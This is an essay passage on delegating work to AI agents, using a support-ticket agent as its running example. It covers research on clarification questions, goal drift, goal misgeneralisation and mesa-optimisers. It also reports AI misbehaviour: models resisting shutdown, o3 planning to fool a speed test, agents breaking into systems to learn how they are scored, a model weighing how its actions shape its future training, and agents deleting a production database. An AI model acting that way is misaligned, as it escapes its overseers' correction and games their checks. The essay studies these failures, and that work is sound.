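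The agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. An agent can submit a question, continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer in existing records. The ticket agent could ask about the kettles and deal with late parcels until the manager replies.

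Some gaps in an instruction are not worth asking about. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from complete tasks, ran agents on the incomplete versions, and classified each omission as outcome-critical, divergent or benign according to how much the final results differed. Unnecessary questions waste the user's effort, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that they can also fill the agent's context with irrelevant or unusable information.

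A subordinate asks for clarification only if it knows it is unsure. A *brief-back*, in which the subordinate tells the principal what it plans to do, can catch misunderstandings that neither side suspects. But Shattuck's company commanders had briefed back their orders and still often went wrong. One likely reason is that they had explained their plans for the situation they expected, and the test began when those plans stopped working.

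Shattuck's remedy is for commanders and subordinates to practise with unexpected situations. The battalion's second-in-command writes three to five situations in which the plan has failed or has succeeded early, but the intent still applies. The commander reasons aloud on video about what each subordinate should do, and each subordinate records their own reasoning about the same situations. They then watch the recordings together and look for differences in both their reasoning and their decisions. The four battalion commanders found the original exercise worthwhile, but Shattuck did not measure whether it improved later decisions.

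The support manager could do this with the ticket agent before opening the queue, by asking how it would handle a held ticket, a complaint from a dead customer's family and a replacement that is out of stock. An agent can answer fifty such questions in a few minutes. The answers would show whether the agent understands the manager's intent, but they would not prove that it will act on that intent. For example, OpenAI's o3 correctly told METR that its plan to fool a speed test went against the user's intention.

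### Whether AI agents notice what is missing

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten language models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by late 2026 standards.

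*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in dialogues where one person instructs another. When it was unclear what a phrase referred to, people usually acted on a guess, while the models sometimes asked. So a subordinate who rarely asks isn't necessarily doing badly, provided the guesses are good.

Some recent models ask more often, but many of their questions are poor. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for simulated users who left some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model asked in more than 5 per cent. Of the 609 questions from all the models, only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated and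 23 per cent were unrelated to any requirement.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and manages what it sees. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks with different pieces of information unclear or missing. Agents in one harness asked in 26.6 per cent of runs on average, and those in the other three asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent. The table shows what happened when information was missing, averaged over all the models and harnesses:

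| Missing information | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimate for both if the agent's questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing. Huang and colleagues estimated the last column from the results the same agents got when given complete instructions.

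A missing goal tends to stop the work, so the principal soon finds out. A missing constraint is more dangerous, because agents that weren't given one finished as often as usual, and every finished run broke a rule that nobody had told them. Some of these rules may have been impossible to guess, so it would be unfair to call every violation a misunderstanding. But the agents seldom asked about constraints, so answering their questions would hardly have helped. The manager who forgets to mention legal holds will likewise see an empty queue, which doesn't show whether the work violated any holds.

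Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied how agents behave when a wrong guess could do damage. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting old branches of a project or undoing a release. Agents asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs, depending on which of five combinations of model and harness was used. When the instruction named the exact target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 per cent of the time. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, this fell to 8.6 per cent.

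The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. But they acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0 per cent when it would affect a shared or live system. This is worrying because the risk of a serious mistake is a good reason to ask, even when the agent is fairly confident. The agents ran on small or older models, and Ji and colleagues had turned off requests for confirmation, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the strongest agents cause damage in normal use.

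A misunderstanding can also be hard to see in the finished work. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions given to three AI agents that search the literature and write reports. The reports met the original need less well, especially when the question had lost its scope or technical terms, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. A manager who reads a sample of the ticket agent's replies could find them accurate and well written without realising that they answer the wrong question.

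When the research agents noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents stated assumptions mainly when the question was especially unclear, so the comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption lowers quality. Stating an assumption at least gives the principal a chance to correct it.

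Su and Cardie suspect that models stay silent partly because training rewards answers that people find helpful and gives models little reason to express doubt. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that coding agents tended not to ask questions unless prompted to, and even then had trouble telling incomplete requests from complete ones. Training seems more promising than prompting. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it was right about whether to ask 84 per cent of the time.

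### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic argues that a model that understands these reasons can apply broad principles in new situations, while specific rules can work badly when nobody anticipated the situation or when the model follows them too rigidly. It keeps fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints, for a few high-stakes behaviours because rules are more predictable and easier to test. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

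Whoever deploys a model can also tell it when to stop and ask, for instance before any irreversible or destructive action. That condition would cover deleting a customer's account, but it might not cover closing a held ticket, which looks routine and can be reopened.

The manager can add a condition to catch misunderstandings, and it will probably work better if it doesn't rely on the agent to notice that something is wrong. In *PersonaCUABench* tasks that involved taking an action, agents checked with the user 78 per cent of the time when the user had asked to review the action first, and 16 per cent of the time when the user had told them to go ahead. "Show me the first reply of each kind before you send it" is therefore likely to catch more misunderstandings than "ask me if anything is unclear".

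## When the subordinate pursues something else

On Friday the support manager finds that the ticket agent has closed 400 tickets from customers whose replacement kettles haven't arrived. The agent may have been pursuing only a short queue. If so, it never adopted the manager's intent, and the third premise of the case for watching less has failed. But the closures could also have other causes, which call for different responses.

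### Four causes of the same result

| Cause | What happened | What should happen after the manager corrects the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the statement | The manager asked for an empty queue and never mentioned waiting for deliveries | The agent keeps these tickets open |
| A misreading | The manager wrote "close it once the replacement is out", meaning delivered, and the agent took this to mean dispatched | The agent waits for delivery |
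| An excess of help | The manager asked for a list of tickets that looked finished, and the agent also closed them to save the manager the trouble | The agent makes the list and stops there |
| A different objective | The manager said to wait for delivery and the agent understood, but it was pursuing a high count of closed tickets | The agent closes them anyway, or finds another way to raise the count |

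Alternatively, the agent may have meant to wait for delivery but looked up the wrong parcels by mistake. That would be a failure of competence, and a clearer instruction wouldn't help.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a more drastic example, in which an agent with authority to fix a storage overflow deletes the company's production database. If the agent was still trying to free up space, its objective hadn't changed, but it chose an action far broader than the job allowed. If it had abandoned the storage problem and set out to destroy data, its objective had changed. The command is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from a command log which happened.

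The amount of harm can't settle the question either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that treating every harmful or unintended outcome as evidence of misalignment turns the word into an untestable explanation for any failure. Negligence law avoids hindsight by judging an action on what the person could have known beforehand. By the same standard, the manager should find out what the agent knew about the deliveries when it closed the tickets.

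Excessive help is easy to mistake for a different objective, since in both cases the agent does something nobody requested. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a test in which agents came across planted instructions while working. Some were cues that helped with the user's task, and others were distractors unrelated to it. GPT-5.5 was the most capable at the tasks but comparatively poor at keeping to them, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept to them about as well as its capability allowed. In one task, three leading agents all used the cue, but only Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the distractor. An agent that follows a distractor may be trying to be useful or may have mistaken a stray sentence for an order, and neither explanation requires the agent to have an aim of its own.

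### Correcting the statement as a test

The last column of the table suggests a test. The manager corrects the instruction, checks that the agent understands it, and gives the agent more work of the same kind. If the behaviour stops, the cause was probably a gap, a misreading or too much help. If it continues, it becomes more likely that the agent is pursuing a different objective.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, had found that models sometimes resist shutdown in the middle of a task, which looks like self-preservation. DeepMind's researchers read the reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.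 The original instructions had contained two aims without clearly ranking them, so the resistance seems to have come from a gap in the stated intent.

The result of such a test can depend on details that have little to do with the agent's aims. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several of which sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often they did so varied with the strength, clarity and location of the instruction to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message. A principal who put a correction in the system prompt might therefore see little change and wrongly suspect that the agent had a competing aim.

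The test can also give false reassurance, because a direct order may outweigh another aim without removing it. An employee who wants to go home early, for example, will usually stay if the boss insists. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had a tendency to avoid shutdown that was too weak to override an explicit instruction. DeepMind's result is compatible with that, although it rules out a strong drive that persists whatever the instructions say.

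Correcting the statement of intent may also block only one way of pursuing the rival objective. An agent that pursues a high ticket count could obey a new rule about deliveries but start splitting complaints into two tickets. The manager should therefore test the corrected intent on cases where the same suspected aim would cause a different kind of misbehaviour.

The agent may also recognise the test. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how its environment will evaluate or reward it "metagaming". Late in one training process, this reasoning became so elaborate in some scenarios that the researchers had trouble telling whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. An agent that recognises a test can still behave badly, because it may guess wrongly what the test rewards. But if it behaves well, that is weak evidence of what it will do with real customers.

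Finally, the behaviour may continue because the agent cannot do what the correction requires. If it has no access to delivery records, it will keep closing the wrong tickets however well it understands the rule. So the manager should not conclude anything from a repeated failure until the agent has shown that it can do the corrected task under some conditions.

### A subordinate with interests of its own

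Principal-agent economics starts from the assumption that people act in their own interest. Suppose the company also employs a person and pays £1 for every closed ticket. Solving a problem takes ten minutes, while closing the ticket with a polite brush-off takes two. The worker can earn £6 an hour by solving problems or £30 by brushing people off, so even someone who understands the company's intent perfectly has a reason to ignore it.

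Explaining the intent again does not change these sums, but changing the pay does. If the company could tell which problems the worker had really solved and paid £6 only for those, solving problems would earn £36 an hour and brush-offs would earn nothing. But the company often can't tell, which is also why it wanted a worker it could trust.

Interests other than pay can also lead a subordinate away from the stated intent. Ambition and rivalry helped push German generals beyond their orders in the Second World War, and a clearer statement of intent is unlikely to have removed either motive. An AI agent doesn't need an income or have a career to advance, so if it pursues something other than the stated intent, the cause must be how somebody built it, trained it or divided up its work.

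### Parts that work against the whole

Dividing a task is risky even when the agent at the top has the right goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an agent that wants to save the world, spends much of its time on the subgoal of making money, and creates a sub-agent that tries only to make money. The sub-agent might suggest plans that look like ordinary ways of making money but would destroy the world to make more of it. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other *subsystem alignment*.

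An article written for the research institute MIRI describes a simple agent with two parts. A belief subsystem tries only to have accurate beliefs. An action subsystem chooses what to do, and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the action subsystem becomes much more capable than the belief subsystem, it may find it easier to fool the belief subsystem than to improve the world. The agent would then believe that everything was going well. A belief subsystem that is too strong could also cause trouble, for example by making the world more predictable at the expense of what the agent is supposed to achieve.

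The ticket agent could end up with a similar structure. Suppose one subagent answers customers, another estimates their satisfaction from their replies, and the orchestrator uses those estimates to judge the answering subagent. That subagent could raise its score by asking every customer to reply "thanks" to confirm receipt. The estimator would count the thanks as satisfaction, and the orchestrator would report a success.

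It is hard to keep a subsystem from pursuing something else by giving it the whole goal. In the example from MIRI's article, a house-building agent should not create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. The sub-agent should care about stairs in the context of houses. But if it has to understand everything about houses, the agent has only created a second house-builder inside itself and saved no work. The sub-agent's goal must somehow refer to the larger one. Otherwise, a sub-agent told to "do X" can end up trying to convince the wider system that it is doing X.

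Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this argument assumes the parts try to optimise long-term goals. A part could instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only its normal methods. When Shah writes a post, for example, he just tries to write a good one and rarely thinks about how it serves his wider aims. Yet he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence to make it as informative as possible. Shah also thought a simpler flaw in the two-part agent was that its belief subsystem can't observe what the agent is doing. If it could, it would easily be able to tell real success from faked success.

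These objections seem strong when an orchestrator hands a subagent a ten-minute job. A subagent that can only pick one of twelve approved replies can do limited damage whatever its aim. Demski and Garrabrant concede that treating the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic. They also think the problem might not be that difficult for subsystems that people design entirely, or for subgoals that an AI explicitly sets. Nobody has a general theory of how far the danger extends. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that the field lacks a good mathematical way to describe agents made up of other agents, including conflicts between the layers.

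### Goals that arise in training

Demski and Garrabrant are more worried about parts that nobody designed. People often don't know how to write a program for a job, so they use machine learning to search a huge range of programs for one that scores well. If the problem is rich enough and the search powerful enough, the program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some goal.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in 2019 in a paper called *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called the training process the *base optimiser* and a learned program that does its own optimising a *mesa-optimiser*, "mesa" being intended as the opposite of "meta". The two can have different objectives, for the following reasons:

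1. Training keeps a program if it does well on the base objective in the training cases.
2. The program has to simplify the problem somehow, since it would gain nothing by repeating the whole original search. It therefore tends to aim at something easier that usually goes along with the base objective.
3. As long as the two objectives favour the same actions in training, training has no reason to remove the difference.
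4. Real use brings new situations, and a capable program may find that they let it pursue its own objective at the expense of the original one.

In MIRI's example, a base optimiser whose objective is to make pizza produces a program whose own objective is to knead dough and chop ingredients. In a worse case, the program understands that it is in training. It might then do well on the base objective only to avoid being changed, and watch for signs that training has ended.

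Testing cannot fully rule out that a subordinate is pursuing something else. Suppose a safe program prints 1 forever, and an unsafe one prints 1 for a long time and then prints 0. Someone who can't read the code can only wait to see whether a 0 appears. Among unsafe programs of length *L*, the longest wait before the first 0 grows faster with *L* than any function a computer could calculate. So no feasible number of 1s can prove that an arbitrary long program is safe. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a program.

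*Goal misgeneralisation* is a broader idea, because it doesn't require the learned program to do any searching of its own. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) credits it to two groups of researchers, led by Langosco and Shah, who published in 2022. It means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong objective there. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes three of the early experiments, all with agents that learned by reinforcement in simple games:

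| Game | What was true in training | What the agent did when this changed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level | Avoided the obstacles skilfully, ran to the end and ignored the coin |
| Maze | The cheese was always in the upper right corner | Found its way to the corner and ignored the cheese |
| Keys and chests | There were twice as many chests as keys | Collected every key, even when half of them had no chest to open |

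The agents failed even though the coin and the cheese were the correct things to reward. The training cases gave the agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Something similar could happen to the ticket agent if its training software let it close a ticket only after the customer had confirmed the solution. The goals "solve the problem" and "get the ticket closed" would then lead to the same behaviour throughout training, and to different behaviour only once the agent worked in a system without that check.

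The mathematics of a simple case shows why training may not correct this. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a way of responding. Policy *i* has the weight *w*ᵢ, which is the probability that the model uses it, and earns the average reward *r*ᵢ in training. Each weight is proportional to exp(*η*ᵢ), and training changes *η*ᵢ at the rate

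*w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *R*),

where *R* is the average reward of the whole mixture. Training raises *η* for policies that do better than average and lowers it for those that do worse, and the weight of any policy that earns less than the best one eventually falls towards zero.

Suppose the ticket model starts with three policies: pursuing closed tickets with probability 0.5, pursuing solutions with probability 0.3 and refusing to work with probability 0.2. In training, the first two receive a reward of 1 and refusing receives 0, so *R* is 0.8. The value of *η* for pursuing closed tickets then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while the value for pursuing solutions rises at only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Training gets rid of the refusals, but it also widens the lead of pursuing closed tickets over pursuing solutions, because pursuing closed tickets was more common at the start, even though both received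 the same reward.

Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated policy selection in a small language model. They first trained it on example answers from two invented characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from the label. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy on those labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. The drop occurred because training had selected Alice's policy of refusing questions labelled B, not because the model had lost the ability to answer them.

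In another version, the labels were years. After training on questions from 2025, the model still performed poorly on questions from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not improve its performance on 2027. A developer who planned to fix such a model by retraining it on recent cases would always be a year behind. Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures in deliberately, so the experiments show that a model can perform well in training and behave badly elsewhere, but not how often this happens by accident.

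There is also evidence that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice or reward hacking, can make it behave badly across a much wider range of subjects, without anyone intending it. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

### Genes and brains

Evolution is the best-known process to have produced subordinates with goals of their own. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins pointed out that genes act too slowly to control an animal from moment to moment. Instead, they build a brain in advance and the brain makes the decisions, much as a programmer prepares a chess computer and takes no part in the game. Dawkins thought the logical end of this trend toward delegation would be a single general instruction for the brain to do whatever it thought best to keep the genes alive, though no species has reached that point.

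The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), comparing the control genes have over behaviour to a leash. A reflex is on a short leash because it produces a fixed response to a particular trigger. Human reasoning is on a long one, which lets people deal with situations that no reflex could handle but also lets them pursue goals that do nothing for their genes. Contraception is the usual example. A desire for sex spread because it led to children, and people now satisfy it while avoiding pregnancy.

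This resembles goal misgeneralisation quite closely. The desire and the reproductive result went together for most of human history, until circumstances changed. It also passes the test of correcting the statement, as few AI examples do. Many people understand what natural selection favoured and feel no obligation to pursue it, so a misunderstanding can't explain their behaviour.

The analogy is weaker as an account of delegation. Genes have no intent, so humans were never given one to adopt or reject. MIRI's article acknowledges that even calling evolution an optimiser is a choice of description. Developers can also write down the goal, train a model on explanations of it, read the model's reasoning and retrain it within days, whereas natural selection could only favour some bodies over others across generations. The example shows that a selection process can produce a capable agent that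 understands the process and pursues something else, but humans are a single case, so it gives no estimate of how often training will produce a mind that pursues something other than what it was trained for.

### Drift during a long task

An agent can start with the right objective and later stop pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this *goal drift* by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, such as maximising profit. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured another goal, such as cutting emissions. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

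The drift score compares how the agent invests with and without this pressure. If it puts 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was maximising profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was emissions. When the prompt added that this was their only goal and that they should completely ignore the other one, drift fell significantly in every case. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

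Much of this drift looks like a gap in the stated intent, one that correcting the statement would fix. A human fund manager whose clients kept writing about emissions might reasonably start considering emissions until someone ruled that out.

Newer models drift less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a similar simulation and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

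In a harder version, the fund had to reduce emissions first and switch to profit after reaching a threshold. Most of the models that took over after the switch recognised that profit was now the goal and spent new money on profitable shares, but they failed to sell the green shares they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the prompt explicitly told the agents to use the whole budget. It could also be an error of competence, in which the models knew the goal but failed to do everything it required. More explicit wording made a large difference to GPT-5 mini and little or none to most of the others.

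The results also depended on the task. In a second simulation, agents were instructed to put insured patients first in an emergency room queue, while messages urged them to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions or returned to them after taking over. Low drift is only as good as the assigned goal, and here it meant that the agent kept ranking patients by insurance.

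Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that how readily an agent drifts from a rule depends on which value the rule favours. They gave three coding agents 12 tasks in a row, along with a rule that favoured one value over another, and added code comments with arguments against the rule. They ran each experiment ten times. When GPT-5 mini had a rule to save time by skipping a security check and the comments supported security, it broke the rule in none of the runs at first and in all of them by the ninth task. It hardly drifted when the rule favoured security and the comments supported speed. Grok Code Fast 1 behaved differently and sometimes exported personal data despite a rule to anonymise it.

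This is fairly good evidence that values from training can displace a stated constraint, even if many principals would welcome those values. But some of the planted comments looked like official notices, including one with a mandatory privacy rule from the company's auditors and a threat to report violations to management. An agent that believed such a notice might have thought the company had changed its mind. It would then have misjudged who had the authority to instruct it, without preferring its own aims to the company's.

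The study also found rule-breaking that looks accidental. Some agents increasingly broke a rule about storing passwords as they went on, even without hostile comments. A second AI model checked for deliberate violations and found none in these cases, so the agents may have lost track of the rule.

### Agents that reason about their own scoring and training

A subordinate's objective is easier to infer from its actions when its reasoning is also visible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems, apparently in large part to learn how an evaluation scored them. Nobody had asked for that information, and it would not have helped a user.

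In October 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its present actions might affect later training. For example, it reasoned that developers might train on its output, so a bad action now would make similar actions more likely in future, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers noticed this reasoning while reading transcripts of standard evaluations. They had not tried to elicit it, and the tasks did not mention training or future models.

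GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. In that sense it was loyal, and the finding doesn't show that it had a rival aim. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning. It could behave well during training so that its goals aren't changed, then pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

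This creates a problem for delegation even when the subordinate is loyal. A subordinate that protects what it believes is the principal's goal may keep protecting it after the principal changes its mind, or when the belief was wrong from the start. The manager who wants to retrain the ticket agent would prefer an agent that leaves its future training to the manager.

### Errors or rival aims?

Many failures have a duller explanation. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) develops the view that AI systems often go wrong because they are a "hot mess", with behaviour that is inconsistent with any goal. It divides a system's error into two parts:

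error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right compensation for a late kettle is £10, and three agents each handle the same complaint many times:

| Agent | What it offers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always £4 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0% |
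| B | £4 or £16, equally often | 0 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| C | £0 or £8, equally often | 36 | 16 | 52 | 31% |

Agents A and B have the same total error, but only A seems to be trying to save money. According to *The Hot Mess of AI*, failures dominated by bias look like the pursuit of a wrong objective, while those dominated by variance look more like industrial accidents. In one artificial setting, variance came to account for almost all of the remaining error as models grew larger. If that holds for real work, very capable agents would typically fail by accident.

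The division is useful, but it doesn't cleanly separate errors from rival aims. Agent A may be using an out-of-date table of compensation rates, with no wish to save money. An agent that does pursue a rival aim, such as raising its ticket count, can look inconsistent because the best way to do that varies from one complaint to the next.

People who study real incidents have the same difficulty. A coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may be pursuing its own objective, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes a system for finding reports of AI scheming that classifies uncertain cases as ordinary error. This is a sensible default, although it will miss some real cases of scheming. Ordinary error should also become a less plausible explanation as models get better at understanding and carrying out complex tasks. As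 capabilities improve, incidents like today's should become rarer if nearly all of them are errors, but a growing proportion should look strategic if some are caused by rival aims.

The agent's written reasoning can help in individual cases. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a procedure for cases where an agent operating a computer has caused harm after a harmless request. An evaluator reads the agent's reasoning to see whether it planned the harm or made a slip, such as clicking on the wrong item, while pursuing something innocent. This works less well if the reasoning leaves out what drove the action.

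At present, most failures in everyday work seem to be errors, but errors can't explain everything. In the reward-hacking experiments, many agents showed that they had noticed the shortcut before they used it, and o3 kept planning to cheat after being told not to. The rival aims with good evidence behind them are mostly narrow, such as finishing the task, scoring well or writing secure code. There is much weaker evidence that agents in ordinary use pursue long-term goals of their own.

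Knowing how the agent was trained could settle some of the remaining cases. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Suppose such a measurement showed that the ticket agent came to close tickets early more often because training rewarded closed tickets. The manager would then have good reason to suspect that the agent was pursuing a different objective, even if each of the 400 closures looked like an honest mistake.

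## How much discretion to give a subordinate whose aims differ

A subordinate can be worth using even if its aims differ from the principal's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who let a financial adviser choose their investments, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser knows more than they do. The support manager may likewise conclude that the ticket agent is worth using, and then has to decide how much freedom to give it.

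Discretion lets a subordinate use what it knows, but also lets it pursue its own aims. Economists have studied this tradeoff since Bengt Holmström's 1977 PhD thesis, which *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes as the theory's usual starting point. In their models, the principal leaves the method open and limits which results the subordinate may choose.

### Setting a cap

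Suppose the ticket agent decides how much compensation to offer each customer. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The agent can work it out from the ticket, but the manager can't without reading the ticket too. The agent always prefers to offer £30 more than the right amount, perhaps because its training rewarded it for satisfied customers.

This is a version of Holmström's standard case, the benchmark in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009). The right amount, *θ*, is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], in units of £100. If the agent pays *y*, the principal's loss is (*y* − *θ*)² and the agent's is (*y* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is the agent's bias, here 0.3. Squaring makes an error of £20 four times as bad as an error of £10. The principal can't pay the agent to behave differently, which is a natural assumption when the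 agent is an AI.

If the manager doesn't delegate, everyone has to get the same amount. The best amount is £50, and the average loss is the variance of *θ*, which is 1/12, or 0.083. If the manager gives the agent full freedom, every payment is £30 too high and the loss is *b*², or 0.090. Full freedom is therefore slightly worse than ignoring the agent's knowledge.

The manager could also let the agent pay any amount up to a cap *c*. The agent then pays *θ* + *b* until it reaches the cap, and pays *c* to everyone whose right amount is above *c* − *b*. The average loss is

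*L*(*c*) = (*c* − *b*)*b*² + (*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³)/3.

The first term comes from the payments below the cap and the second from the payments at the cap. Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. Putting this back into the formula gives

*L* = (1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

For *b* = 0.3, the best cap is £70. It reduces the loss from 0.090 under full freedom to 0.054, which is low enough to make delegation worthwhile when full freedom would not.

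| Right amount | No delegation | Full freedom | Cap of £70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £50 | £40 | £40 |
| £40 | £50 | £70 | £70 |
| £70 | £50 | £100 | £70 |
| £100 | £50 | £130 | £70 |
| Average loss over all customers | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When the agent pays £70, the manager can infer only that the right amount is between £40 and £100. The midpoint of that range is £70, so with that information the manager would also have chosen the cap.

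A smaller bias justifies a higher cap. At *b* = 0.1 the agent may pay up to £90, and the loss is only 0.009. Full freedom is better than a flat £50 only when the bias is below about £29. A cap is better than a flat £50 until the bias reaches £50, where the best cap is itself £50 and the agent has no useful discretion left. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that the principal can't improve on this cap by making the rule partly random.

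Alonso and Matouschek (2004) note in *Relational Delegation* that some firms let division managers approve investments up to a certain size, while their superiors decide on larger ones.

### Asking for advice instead

The manager could keep the decision and ask the agent what to pay, but the agent has a reason to exaggerate. It would add its bias to every figure if the manager believed them all, and would add more if the manager subtracted the bias.

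Some information can still get through. In a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, the adviser can credibly say only which of a few ranges the right amount falls into. With a bias of £10 and one round of advice, the ticket agent can at best say whether the right amount is above or below £30. The manager then pays £15 or £65, the middle of each range. If the right amount is exactly £30, the agent would like to pay £40, which is £25 away from both payments, so it has no preference between them. It prefers £15 when the right amount is lower and £65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

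The average loss from this advice is 0.031, compared with 0.010 under full freedom. At a bias of £25 or more, no such ranges exist and the advice is useless, so the manager sets a flat £50. At a bias of £30, this is better than full freedom but worse than the cap. These results fit Dessein's (2002) general finding that a principal does better by delegating than by asking for advice unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

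Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. Presumably a subordinate that expects rejections proposes whatever will get through, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows.

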